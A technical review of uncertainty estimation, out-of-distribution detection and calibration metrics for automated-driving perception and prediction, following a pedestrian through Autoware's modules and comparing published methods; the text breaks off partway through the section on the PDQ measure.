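# Uncertainty estimation and out-of-distribution detection for driving perception and prediction

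## What driving software predicts and how it can be wrong

Automated vehicles run software that turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, forecasts how other road users will move and chooses a path for the car. Neural networks trained on large collections of labelled recordings produce most of the descriptions and a growing share of the forecasts. Their outputs are estimates, so a network can place a pedestrian a metre from where she stands, label a cyclist as a pedestrian or miss somebody entirely. Any of these errors can come with a high confidence score.

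Uncertainty estimation methods attach to each output a measure of how wrong it may be. Out-of-distribution detection, a related field, tries to detect inputs unlike the network's training data. Either kind of method works for a car if its score rises when the model is wrong, especially in places, weather and sensor conditions that the training data did not include.

### One pedestrian, from sensor to plan

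Most conventional designs divide the work among modules that pass messages to one another. The documentation for Autoware, an open-source driving system, is detailed enough to trace how its modules would handle a woman stepping off the kerb 40 metres ahead of the car.

A lidar on the roof measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses. The woman appears as a small cluster of points, normally without uncertainty estimates. Cameras add pixels. Neither sensor measures the important fact that she is a person about to cross. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes more generally that the quantities a planner needs, including object boxes and pedestrian intent, are largely inferred.

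The detector makes the first inference. In the default set-up that Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* describes, a network called CenterPoint takes the lidar points and outputs boxes, each with a position, size, class and score. Autoware's modules exchange data through ROS, a common robotics framework, whose *ObjectClassification* message has twelve possible labels, including PEDESTRIAN and UNKNOWN, and a "classification probability" between 0 and 1. Autoware also gives each object an existence probability, which is a separate estimate of whether anything is there. Neither probability measures how far off the box may be. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Feng, Harakeh and colleagues, 2020) explains that networks usually output box coordinates without an error range, so engineers must modify a detector to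 get one.

The detector then discards boxes that score below a cut-off. By default, this is 0.35 for CenterPoint and 0.2 for BEVDet, a camera-based alternative. If CenterPoint scores the woman at 0.34, it discards her box, and no later module receives any indication from it that there was possibly a pedestrian. As a partial backstop, the planner also receives the raw obstacle points, whatever their class, and a grid map of blind spots from which something could emerge, according to Autoware's *Perception component design*.

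Next, a tracker links detections over time and estimates velocity. Autoware's *multi_object_tracker* uses an extended Kalman filter, which predicts where each object should be, compares this with the new detection and blends the two according to how much error it assumes in each. This step can express uncertainty in more detail than any other in the chain. In ROS's *TrackedObjectKinematics* message, position, velocity and acceleration each come with a covariance, a matrix that gives the size and direction of the expected error. But a covariance is only as accurate as the error figures that go into it, and some of the inputs are coarse. For every detector, a settings file holds yes-or-no flags for whether the tracker should rely on its existence probability, sizes, classes and orientations, and these flags have the same values in sunshine and in snow. The class label also matters because pedestrians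 and bicycles have different motion models. In the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, a test car's software kept reclassifying a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

The software then forecasts where each road user will go. One of Autoware's options for this is SIMPL, a learned model that by default outputs six possible paths per road user, each with one score, according to Autoware's documentation. ROS's *PredictedPath* format stores a path as a list of positions and headings, a time step and a single confidence. It can assign a confidence of 0.3 to a path on which a pedestrian crosses, but it has no field for how far to either side of that path she may walk.

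SIMPL's software also deletes paths that score below 0.15. Suppose the model gives 0.30 to a path on which the woman stops at the kerb, and 0.14 to each of five paths on which she crosses at different speeds and angles. The filter removes all five crossing paths, so the planner receives only the stopping path, even though the model gave crossing a total probability of 70%.

The planner chooses the car's own path and speed, and a separate validation step, in Autoware's design, checks the result. How much of the doubt survives to this point depends on the module. One Autoware module that adapts the car's speed to other road users checks, for objects outside the car's path, only whether "the highest confident predicted path" collides with it. The remaining forecasts play no part in that check. This seems to be common. *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes uncertainty estimates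 as rarely part of planning or control and mostly a diagnostic, and *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) adds that work on perception seldom asks whether resolving a given doubt would change the plan at all. (If the woman is walking away from the road, a vague estimate of her position may not matter.)

There is some evidence that passing uncertainty on to the planner helps. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) compared two pipelines that passed on different amounts of class uncertainty, using simulations in which the car's actions change what happens next. The one that passed on more generalised better to complex scenarios. Shah and colleagues also warn that such planners may be sensitive to badly calibrated forecasts. A planner that uses uncertainty estimates will use them even when they are wrong.

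The *Sensor-Centric Survey* shows how that could happen with a thought experiment in which each step is ordinary. A camera rotates by one degree relative to the lidar, which shifts objects sideways by 1.75 metres at a range of 100 metres. The software then pairs a pedestrian in the image with the wrong lidar points. The resulting track looks consistent, so its covariance stays small and the forecasts are too narrow. As a result, the planner accepts a gap in traffic that is more dangerous than it calculated.

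### Scores that look like probabilities

A classification score begins as a set of unbounded raw numbers, one for each class, called logits. The softmax function exponentiates each logit $z_c$ and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one:

$$s_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Many detectors apply a sigmoid instead, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which squeezes each logit into the range from 0 to 1 on its own.

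Suppose the logits for the woman are 4 for pedestrian, 1 for cyclist and 0 for car. Softmax gives "pedestrian" a score of 0.94. Doubling all three logits raises the score to 0.997. The ranking stays the same, so a network with doubled logits would give the same right and wrong answers with more confidence. The formula does not tie the score to how often such answers are correct. Training creates some connection, because the usual loss function penalises confident mistakes on the training examples, but Feng and colleagues cite several findings that the resulting probabilities do not match observed frequencies.

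The scores can help to rank answers from more to less reliable, even when their values mean little. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), an early and influential study, found that softmax probabilities have a "poor direct correspondence to confidence" but tend to be lower for wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs than for correct answers.

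Forecast scores can be further still from probabilities. Older documentation from TIER IV, a company that develops Autoware, describes a forecaster that measures how far a car's position and heading deviate from each nearby lane, uses the inverse of that distance as the "confidence", and rescales the results to sum to one. With distances of 1 and 4, the two lanes get 0.8 and 0.2. These scores are not based on how often cars in that position take each lane.

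### Noise and ignorance

Researchers usually divide uncertainty by its source. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise or missing information in the data. If the woman were at the far edge of the lidar's range, with four or five points on her coat, even a perfectly trained network would have trouble distinguishing her from a post, and more training data would not add points. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. Feng and colleagues give the example of a motorised tricycle, which is common in Asian cities and very rare in Western Europe. The sensor may record it clearly, but a detector trained on European streets lacks examples of it. More suitable training data would fix this.

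There is a standard way to write the division down, which *The Road to Safety* (2024), a review of uncertainty methods for driving perception, sets out. It imagines many networks, with different parameters $\theta$, that all fit the training data, and measures spread by entropy $H$, which for two classes is 1 bit at an even split and 0 at certainty:

$$\underbrace{H\big[\mathbb{E}_\theta\, p(y\mid x,\theta)\big]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\, H\big[p(y\mid x,\theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \text{epistemic}$$

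If two such networks both give "pedestrian" 0.5 and "post" 0.5, their average is an even split, which has one bit of uncertainty. Each network's own prediction is also maximally uncertain, so the whole bit is aleatoric. If one network instead gives "pedestrian" 1.0 and the other gives "post" 1.0, the average is the same, but neither prediction is uncertain on its own, so the whole bit is epistemic. A single network can't reveal this disagreement, which is why most ways of estimating epistemic uncertainty need several networks or a substitute for them.

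*The Road to Safety* points out that the aleatoric term in this formula depends on the model, because it covers the uncertainty that the model treats as irreducible, though many authors describe it as a fixed property of the data. A network trained only in clear weather has had little chance to learn how much noise fog adds, so its aleatoric estimate may stay low in fog when it should rise.

### Calibration, and the road that differs from the training data

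A detector is *calibrated* if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of detections scored 0.8 should be correct. It should also be *sharp*, with probabilities close to 0 or 1 where the evidence allows. A detector that gave every box a score equal to its overall success rate would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help distinguish correct detections from incorrect ones.

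Calibration describes groups of detections, which limits what it can show about any single alarm. Suppose a detector gives 1,000 detections a score of 0.8, 900 by day and 100 at night. Of these, 765 of the daytime detections (85%) and 35 of the night detections (35%) are correct. Overall, 800 of the 1,000 are correct, so the detector is well calibrated at that score, even though about two-thirds of these night detections are wrong. Expected calibration error, the usual summary, pools the whole test set and would not reveal this unless someone computed it separately for night. It also counts only the boxes the detector outputs, so it leaves out any pedestrian the detector misses.

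A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Weather is the obvious cause, but a new city also has unfamiliar vehicles and road layouts, and a replacement lidar produces a different pattern of points. People may also step into traffic in places where the training recordings show them waiting. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses the common distinction between covariate shift, where the same kinds of things look different (a street in fog), and semantic shift, where the content of the scene is new (the tricycle, or an odd interaction between familiar objects).

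An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input is one that differs from those the training data represent. How different it must be to count as OOD is a matter of choice. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a standard set of small photographs step by step, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%, but no step in the series is a natural cutoff.

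Networks often assign a high probability to one of the known classes when an input is far from the training data, though ideally they would spread the probability evenly over the classes. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023), a master's thesis, summarises theory and experiments that show this. The result is a *confident error*, meaning a wrong output with high confidence or low stated uncertainty. This is the worst case for a driving system because it does not trigger any safeguard that relies on a drop in the confidence score.

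### Three jobs for one signal

Authors often use "uncertainty" for quite different signals. Some estimate the likely *size* of an error, for instance whether the woman's position is accurate to within 30 centimetres or two metres. A planner can use that estimate directly to set clearance. Others mark an *input* as unfamiliar, as when slush covers half the lens. Still others predict that a particular *output* is wrong, for instance that the box labelled "traffic cone" is really a crouching child. Guérin and colleagues call this last task out-of-model-scope detection, and argue that it is what a safety monitor needs to do.

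Detecting unfamiliar inputs is at best a proxy for predicting errors. The brightened photographs were unfamiliar, but the network still classified 80.4% of them correctly, so a monitor that rejected them all would have discarded about four correct answers for every wrong one. In a car, such false alarms would mean braking unnecessarily. Networks also make errors on familiar inputs. Guérin and colleagues' classifier got 127 of its own 50,000 training images wrong, and a driving system could miss a pedestrian half hidden by a parked van on a sunny street, even though such scenes are very familiar from driving data.

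They also measured the gap by simulating a perfect OOD detector, one that flags every unfamiliar image and no familiar one, and counting how many of the classifier's errors it caught. They could do this because they knew which test images came from outside the training distribution. Even when the unfamiliar images showed classes the network had never learned, so that every answer on them was wrong, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of all errors in at least half of the 18 experiments. It did worse with blurred or brightened images. The percentages come from 2022 classifiers of small images and should not be applied to a modern lidar detector. But a lidar detector can also make errors on familiar inputs, which OOD detectors are not built to find.

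Many methods called OOD detectors do not strictly test for unfamiliar input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that the common ones test whether an input produces atypical internal features or an unconfident prediction, and that neither reliably shows whether the input belongs to a different distribution. Dario and colleagues point out that when a monitor based on the network's internal features raises an alarm, the scene may be strange or the network may have misread an ordinary one, and the alarm does not distinguish the two. They would therefore class such monitors as error predictors and judge them by the errors they catch.

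They also distinguish a simpler kind of monitor, which checks whether the vehicle is inside its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which engineers designed it. Fixed rules on position or speed can do much of this checking. Being inside the domain is also not the same as being familiar from training. In the runway images that Dario and colleagues used for an aircraft-landing experiment, only about 64% of the training set lay inside the intended landing conditions, so many inputs from outside those conditions would still be familiar to a network trained on the whole set.

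### Stacks trained as one piece

Some newer designs train the chain from sensors to planned path jointly, so that errors in the plan also adjust the layers that interpret the scene. These designs tend to expose fewer intermediate outputs, which leaves engineers fewer places to read a class score or a covariance. Autoware's learned diffusion planner makes a partial change of this kind by taking in tracked objects before their paths are forecast. An engineer can still inspect the covariances on the woman's track, but the planner no longer receives a list of her possible paths with a probability for each.

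Designers then have to add a way for the model to output uncertainty. *SUPER-AD* (2025) estimates a map of confidence in which areas are drivable, computed over the model's internal bird's-eye view of the scene, and feeds it into planning. Other researchers have estimated uncertainty in the final steering angle. The car can act on either estimate, but neither identifies the pedestrian as what the model is uncertain about, which makes it harder to check afterwards whether the model was uncertain about the right thing.

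## Object detectors that report how sure they are

Engineers usually estimate the error in a detector's boxes by giving the network extra outputs that predict a variance, or expected squared error, for each number that describes a box. This takes little extra computation because one run of the network produces both the boxes and the variances. Training the variance outputs is harder because human labellers can mark where a box should be but not how wrong the network will be about it.

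### Learning a variance without labels

A 3D box usually has seven numbers: three for its centre, three for its size and one for its heading. Take one of them, such as the pedestrian's distance from the car. The network outputs a best guess $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which together define a Gaussian (a bell curve) over the true distance $y$:

$$p(y)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

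Training pushes the network to give high density to the true values, which is the same as making the negative logarithm of the density small. Leaving out a constant, that is

$$L=\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\tfrac12\log\sigma^2$$

The squared-error term shrinks as $\sigma$ grows, so a network that minimised it alone would output an infinite $\sigma$ for every prediction. The logarithm prevents this by adding a penalty that grows with $\sigma$.

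Suppose the prediction is off by 1 metre. With $\sigma$ = 0.25 m the loss is 8 − 1.39, or about 6.6. With $\sigma$ = 1 m it is 0.5, and with $\sigma$ = 2 m it is about 0.82. The loss is lowest when $\sigma$ equals the size of the error. The network cannot compute its error in any single case, so $\sigma$ settles near the typical (root-mean-square) error among training cases with similar inputs. If the network misplaces half of all distant pedestrians by 0.3 m and the other half by 0.9 m, and cannot distinguish the two groups from its input, the best $\sigma$ for all of them is about 0.67 m.

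The loss increases more when $\sigma$ is too small than when it is too large. For the 1-metre error, a $\sigma$ four times too small raises the loss 6.1 above its minimum, while a $\sigma$ four times too large raises it by only 0.9.

In practice the network usually outputs $\log\sigma^2$, which can be any number, positive or negative, and still gives a positive variance.

Heading needs a different curve because angles wrap around. A prediction of 179° and a true heading of −179° are 2° apart, but a Gaussian on the raw numbers would count an error of 358°. The von Mises distribution is a bell curve on a circle, with a concentration $\kappa$ instead of a variance. At $\kappa=0$ every direction is equally likely, and $\kappa\approx33$ corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10°. For a heading error $\Delta\theta$ the loss is

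$$L_\theta=\log I_0(\kappa)-\kappa\cos\Delta\theta$$

where $I_0$, a modified Bessel function, grows with $\kappa$ and so penalises more concentration than the errors justify. Zhong, Zhu and Peng (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Voxel based 3D Object Detection and Tracking with von-Mises Loss*, added this loss and Gaussian variances to a lidar detector called SECOND, and a tracker that used the results did better than one with a constant covariance. A single von Mises curve has only one peak, though, so it cannot express that a parked car may be facing either way.

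A detector needs no extra output to express uncertainty about an object's class, since softmax already gives a probability for each class. Some designs still predict a variance for each logit. In the 2020 comparison by Feng and colleagues, the added variance made no difference to the likelihood of the true class when the test images came from the same dataset as the training images.

### What the variances respond to

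In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, Feng, Rosenbaum and Dietmayer (2018) built an early detector of this kind to find vehicles in lidar data. It described each box by the 24 coordinates of its eight corners and predicted a variance for each coordinate. They trained it on 9,918 frames from KITTI, a widely used set of recordings from Karlsruhe, and tested it on 2,010 others.

The variances reflected what the sensor could see. They rose with distance (a correlation of 0.54), because a far vehicle returns fewer points, and they were smaller for corners facing the lidar than for corners hidden behind the vehicle. However, they had little relation to accuracy, as boxes that overlapped the true vehicle badly had, on average, about the same variance as boxes that fitted it well. The disagreement among 40 runs with Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, did follow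 accuracy, but the system then processed only 0.3 frames a second.

Cameras and lidars produce different patterns. For cars in KITTI, Feng and colleagues measured how strongly the predicted box variance, scaled by box size, correlated with two causes of difficulty:

| Detector | Distance | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, 2D boxes in the image | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Lidar, boxes seen from above | 0.55 | 0.13 |

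Lidar points become sparser with distance, while in images the main problem is that objects block one another. A 2D image box has no depth, so its variance cannot include depth error, the error that matters for braking. The low camera figure for distance therefore does not mean that cameras locate far cars well.

Feng, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Uncertainties for Deep Multi-modal Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, tested whether the variances also match human judgements of difficulty. Annotators marked each car in recordings from southern Germany as "Sure" or "Unsure", depending on how hard it was to label. The lidar part of the detector gave higher variances to the "Unsure" cars, even after a statistical correction for distance, occlusion and the number of lidar points. The human label and these three factors together explained 43% of the variation in box variance, so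 more than half of it had other causes.

### Merging the overlapping boxes

Many detectors output dozens of overlapping boxes for one pedestrian. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the boxes that are left. The variance that remains is therefore that of the highest-scoring box, which may not be the best-placed one. NMS also discards any disagreement among the boxes, such as when half of them end at a woman's shoulder and half include her suitcase.

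A detector can use its predicted variances to lower the scores of uncertain boxes. *Gaussian YOLOv3* (Choi, Chun and colleagues, 2019) extends YOLOv3, a fast camera detector, to predict a variance between 0 and 1 for each of the four box coordinates. It then multiplies the usual score, the object score times the class score, by one minus the average variance. A box with an object score of 0.9, a class score of 0.9 and an average variance of 0.5 scores about 0.41, below the paper's cut-off of 0.5.

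On KITTI, this method cut false detections from 1,681 to 985 and raised correct ones from 13,575 to 14,560. On BDD100K, a larger and more varied collection of driving video, false detections fell by a similar 41%. The method added 0.04% to the computation. Multiplying scores by a number below one and keeping the same cut-off will always remove some boxes, so it cannot explain the increase in correct detections. Choi and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the new loss, which also changes what the network learns about the boxes themselves. Their rule has a drawback for a planner, because it combines doubt about whether an object is there with doubt about where its edges are. A pedestrian who is certainly there but whose outline is unclear, perhaps because a van hides her legs, can fall below the cut-off and be discarded.

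Harakeh, Smart and Waslander (2019), in *BayesOD*, kept the information in the redundant boxes instead. Their method groups overlapping boxes and treats each as a separate measurement of the same object. For a single coordinate, the combined estimate is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}=\sum_i\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2},\qquad \mu=\sigma^2\sum_i\frac{\mu_i}{\sigma_i^2}$$

If one box puts the pedestrian at 40.0 m with $\sigma$ = 0.5 m and another at 40.6 m with $\sigma$ = 1 m, combining them gives 40.12 m with $\sigma$ = 0.45 m, because more certain boxes get more weight. *BayesOD* also predicts a full covariance matrix for each box, which can represent correlated errors. For instance, when only the near side of a car is visible, an error in the estimated length also shifts the centre.

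The formula assumes that the boxes' errors are independent given the true box. This is doubtful, since one network computed all the boxes from nearly the same pixels. Ten boxes with $\sigma$ = 0.5 m would combine to a $\sigma$ of 0.16 m, even if all ten were wrong in the same direction for the same reason.

The method nevertheless did well in the 2020 comparison. Feng and colleagues found that earlier studies used different detectors, datasets and measures, so they rebuilt the main methods on one camera detector, RetinaNet, and trained them all on BDD100K. The table gives some results on familiar data. Mean average precision (mAP) is the standard accuracy score for detectors. The box loss is the negative log-likelihood of the true boxes, and lower is better.

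| Method | mAP (%) | Box loss | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified detector | 28.6 | – | 22.0 |
| Variance head with NMS | 28.5 | 15.3 | 15.0 |
| Variance head with Bayesian fusion | 28.7 | 13.1 | 9.8 |
| Spread of the overlapping boxes, no variance head | 26.9 | 2,422 | 15.2 |
| Five networks with variance heads | 29.2 | 15.2 | 6.1 |

Estimating uncertainty directly from the spread of overlapping boxes, without a variance head, worked very badly. A reliable covariance estimate needs many independent boxes, and a few outliers can ruin it. Accuracy scores hardly reveal the problem because mAP ignores variances, so two detectors with the same boxes but very different variances get the same mAP. Most of the studies in the review reported only mAP. They showed that predicting variances could improve the boxes, but not whether the variances were accurate.

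Bayesian fusion had the lowest box loss of the single-run methods, though it took about 36 milliseconds longer per image than NMS. It also did best on a more practical test, separating correct detections from false ones with a threshold on box uncertainty. For the other methods, even the best threshold was wrong roughly 48% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The box uncertainty from a variance head with ordinary NMS was therefore almost useless for identifying false detections.

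### Queries and occupancy grids

Many newer 3D detectors replace the dense grid of candidate boxes with a fixed set of vectors called queries. The network refines each query over several steps using relevant parts of the sensor data, then outputs either one box or "no object" for it. Training pairs every real object with a single query, so the network learns to avoid duplicates and NMS becomes mostly unnecessary.

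Variances are easy to add to such a design. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) attached a separate head to each of 900 queries, in one detector that uses six cameras and another that uses lidar. The head outputs six variances for centre and size and a concentration for heading, and is trained with losses of the kind described above. Its raw output still needs correction. On familiar scenes, the camera detector's position intervals missed their nominal coverage by 4.4 percentage points on average. A rule that set the variance from distance alone, fitted for each class on held-out data, missed by 2.4 points.

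Some systems predict an occupancy grid instead of boxes. They divide the space around the car into small cubes, called voxels, and predict whether each one is empty and, if not, what fills it. This helps with objects that do not fit a box well, such as a fallen tree. These systems do not estimate an object's position or size, so they have no variance to report for either, and uncertainty has to come from each voxel's class probabilities or from the network's internal features.

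*OCCUQ* (Heidrich, Beemelmanns and colleagues, 2025) compares these options on SurroundOcc, a network that uses six cameras to predict a grid of 640,000 voxels, each half a metre wide. The paper's own method fits a Gaussian to the internal features that the network produces for each class on the training data. At test time, it treats a voxel as unfamiliar if its features lie far from all of these Gaussians. To make distances between features meaningful, the method also replaces the last part of the network with layers that limit how much a small change in input can alter the output.

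They then fed the network images with simulated faults, including snow, fog and a missing camera, and averaged the uncertainty over each scene. The entropy of the class probabilities was higher for a random corrupted scene than for a random clean one only 54% of the time (chance is 50%). An ensemble of five networks reached 70%, and feature density 80%. Feature density took 0.45 seconds per scene, compared with 0.42 for the unmodified network and 2.11 for the ensemble, which also needed five times the memory.

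The results were much weaker when the fault affected only the front camera. Feature density then reached 58%, and a threshold that caught 95% of the faulty cases would also have flagged 94% of the clean ones. Local information is most useful to a planner, which could slow down for a doubtful region ahead but can do little with a general warning about the whole scene.

### How the loss can spoil the boxes

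The likelihood loss trains the box and its variance together, and each affects the other. The gradient with respect to the predicted position has magnitude equal to the error divided by $\sigma^2$. For a 1-metre error, this is 16 when $\sigma$ = 0.25 m but only 0.25 when $\sigma$ = 2 m, so the network learns far less about position from examples it assigns a high variance.

Giving an example less weight can be useful when its label is noisy or the car has only three lidar points on it. Feng and colleagues credit this weighting for their 2018 detector's improvement over a version without variances, from 0.634 to 0.651 on a score that combines missed and false detections. In their later study with annotators, average precision rose by up to six points for cars 50 to 70 metres away.

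The likelihood loss can also make detectors less accurate. Distant pedestrians, for example, may be difficult but learnable, and early in training the network can lower its loss on them by raising $\sigma$ instead of improving the boxes. The larger $\sigma$ then weakens the training signal for those boxes, so they improve little. In *Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors*, Harakeh and Waslander (2021) trained three camera detectors on everyday photographs with the likelihood loss and with the energy score, an alternative that compares samples from the predicted distribution with the true box. The likelihood loss gave a lower mAP for all three, by 2.9 points for DETR (a query-based detector), 0.9 for RetinaNet and 0.2 for Faster R-CNN.

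DETR's predicted distributions were too wide even for its accurate boxes, which Harakeh and Waslander trace to the training examples. DETR trains on many predicted boxes that barely overlap their targets, whereas Faster R-CNN trains on few. Because the loss penalises a $\sigma$ that is too small much more than one that is too large, many large errors push up the variances for all boxes.

The energy score largely fixed this, and cut DETR's calibration error for boxes from 0.051 to 0.007. But the wide distributions from the likelihood loss had described the error on badly placed boxes better. Harakeh and Waslander accept this trade-off because correct boxes outnumber badly placed ones by at least two to one. It is less clearly justified for a car, because the badly placed boxes are the dangerous ones.

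Other remedies address the scale of the variances more directly. Some detectors learn to match a narrow distribution around each label instead of its exact value, and Feng and colleagues report that this makes training more stable. Engineers can also use held-out data to rescale the variances after training.

### Unfamiliar objects

A variance head learns the size of the network's errors on its training data. Nothing in the loss makes the variance rise for an input unlike that data. If the motorised tricycle is 15 metres away in clear weather and covered in lidar points, the head may well output a small variance even if the box leaves out half the vehicle, because it has learned that near objects with many points have small errors.

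Two studies found that variances become unreliable outside the range of training. RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN learn box positions mainly from candidates that already overlap the true object by 50% to 90%. Harakeh and Waslander found that uncertainty fell within that range as boxes got better, as it should. Below 50% the relation reversed, and the worst boxes had lower uncertainty than mediocre ones. DETR, which trains on the whole range, did not have this problem. Feng and colleagues saw a similar problem in their lidar detector. Its variances were mostly random noise in regions that the network scored as almost certainly empty, because the loss never applied to boxes there.

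Tests on new datasets can hide the problem. Feng and colleagues trained detectors on BDD100K and tested them on recordings from Lyft. For cars and people, the mAP of the version with a variance head fell from 41% to 6%, but the quality scores for its box variances barely changed. Those scores covered only boxes that overlapped a real object by at least 70%, which excluded most of the failures.

Harakeh and Waslander also provide the strongest evidence that the variance can rise on unfamiliar input, even though the loss does not require it. They showed their detectors photographs with none of the 80 kinds of object in the training data. They found that false boxes on these photographs had higher uncertainty than false boxes on familiar images, whichever loss they had used in training, and concluded that variance heads can reliably capture such a shift. However, their result describes the distribution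 over many boxes in everyday photographs and does not establish how often a single strange vehicle on the road would get a high variance. The detector also gives a variance only for the boxes it outputs, so an object it misses completely has none.

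## How uncertainty estimates are scored

A detector can score well on a benchmark for uncertainty estimates and still be dangerous, partly because most of the measures leave out the objects it misses. Developers can also improve their scores on many of these measures without making the uncertainty estimates more accurate.

### Calibration of detection scores

An evaluator first has to decide which detections are correct. A detection usually counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps enough with a real object. Overlap is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and a common cut-off is 0.5. Some driving tests use distance instead. Beemelmanns and colleagues, for example, count a 3D box as correct if its centre is within 2 metres of the real object's centre.

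Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, introduced the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE). It sorts detections into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its precision, the share of its detections that are correct:

$$\text{D-ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{confidence}_b-\text{precision}_b\big|$$

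Suppose a detector outputs 100 boxes at confidence 0.9, of which 70 are correct, and 100 at confidence 0.5, of which 50 are correct. The gaps between confidence and the fraction of correct boxes are 0.2 and 0. Each bin holds half the boxes, so the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) is 0.10.

Küppers and colleagues point out that missed objects have no confidence score to calibrate. A detector can therefore improve its D-ECE by outputting fewer boxes. In the example, deleting every box scored 0.9 would cut the error from 0.10 to zero but lose 70 correct detections. Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, warn that measures of this type favour discarding nearly all predictions. They propose an object-level calibration error, which groups predictions by real object so that each miss adds a penalty.

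A detector can also lower its D-ECE by outputting more boxes. If the detector adds 1,800 boxes at confidence 0.05, of which 90 are right, D-ECE falls to 0.01, although the overconfident boxes are still there. *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (2021) describes an alternative, average calibration error, which gives every bin equal weight. The average calibration error in this example would be 0.07.

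Evaluators usually remove low-scoring boxes first, and the cut-off they choose can decide which method ranks best. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) found that most studies compute D-ECE on boxes scoring above 0.30. When they compared calibration methods on everyday photographs, Cal-DETR came first only at that cut-off. At all the others, a simple rescaling of the scores clearly beat it.

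The choice of bins matters because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. Suppose 100 boxes are scored 0.9 and 80 of them are right, while another 100 are scored 0.8 and 90 are right. Putting the two groups in separate bins gives a D-ECE of 0.10, but putting them in a single bin gives zero. Errors in different parts of the image can cancel in the same way. Küppers and colleagues showed that one detector's calibration error grew towards the edges of the image, where a pedestrian stepping off the kerb often first appears. They therefore also bin boxes by position and size.

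*Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), which studies person detection in infrared drone images, finds that averaging over images instead of detections fundamentally changes the estimated error.

### Adding location and class

D-ECE treats a box that barely passes the overlap test the same as a perfect one. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, introduced a location-aware version, LaECE, which compares confidence with precision multiplied by the average IoU of the correct boxes. It does this for each of $K$ classes $c$ and averages the results:

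$$\text{LaECE}=\frac1K\sum_{c}\sum_b\frac{n_{b}^{c}}{n^{c}}\,\big|\text{confidence}_b^c-\text{precision}_b^c\times\overline{\text{IoU}}_b^c\big|$$

Kuzucu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two detected cars whose boxes have IoUs of 0.74 and 0.48. With an IoU cut-off of 0.5, D-ECE is lowest if the detector gives them confidence scores of 1 and 0, and LaECE is lowest if it gives them 0.74 and 0. Their own variant, LaECE₀, drops the cut-off, so the ideal scores are 0.74 and 0.48.

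For 3D boxes, Beemelmanns and colleagues replace IoU with a quality score that falls from 1 to 0 as the centre error grows from zero to 2 metres. A pedestrian placed half a metre from their true position has a quality of 0.75. This has a drawback, because the confidence is no longer a probability. A confidence of 0.75 could mean that a pedestrian is certainly there but half a metre from the predicted position, or that there is a 25% chance nobody is there, and a planner might respond differently to each. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that LaECE also leaves out missed objects.

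Averaging calibration error by class gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. Suppose a detector assigns a confidence of 0.8 to 9,500 car detections and 500 cyclist detections, and 78% of the car detections but only 50% of the cyclist detections are correct. The calibration error is 0.034 when all detections are pooled and 0.16 when it is computed for each class and then averaged.

A large calibration error for a rare class may reflect a small sample rather than poor calibration. Kuzucu et al. and Beemelmanns et al. both use 25 bins, so 100 cyclist detections spread evenly would put four in each bin. In a bin of four detections scored 0.8, even a perfectly calibrated detector would show an average gap of 0.16 between confidence and accuracy by chance.

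One way to bring missed objects back is to report a separate accuracy measure that counts them. Kuzucu and colleagues use the localisation-recall-precision error (LRP):

$$\text{LRP}=\frac{N_{\text{false}}+N_{\text{missed}}+\sum_{\text{correct}}\text{location error}}{N_{\text{false}}+N_{\text{missed}}+N_{\text{correct}}}$$

If a detector finds eight of ten pedestrians with an average location error of 0.25 and adds two false boxes, its LRP error is 0.5. Deleting correct boxes can improve a detector's D-ECE, but it raises the LRP error.

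### One number for everything: PDQ

Hall, Dayoub and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Object Detection*, tried to combine class, location and missed objects in one measure, probability-based detection quality (PDQ). They match each detection to at most one real object and give each pair two qualities. Label quality $Q_L$ is the probability the detector gave to the true class. Spatial quality is $Q_S=e^{-(L_{FG}+L_{BG})}$. The foreground loss $L_{FG}$ is high if the detector gives the object's own pixels a low probability of belonging to it, and the background loss $L_{BG}$ is high if it gives pixels outside the true box a high one. Then

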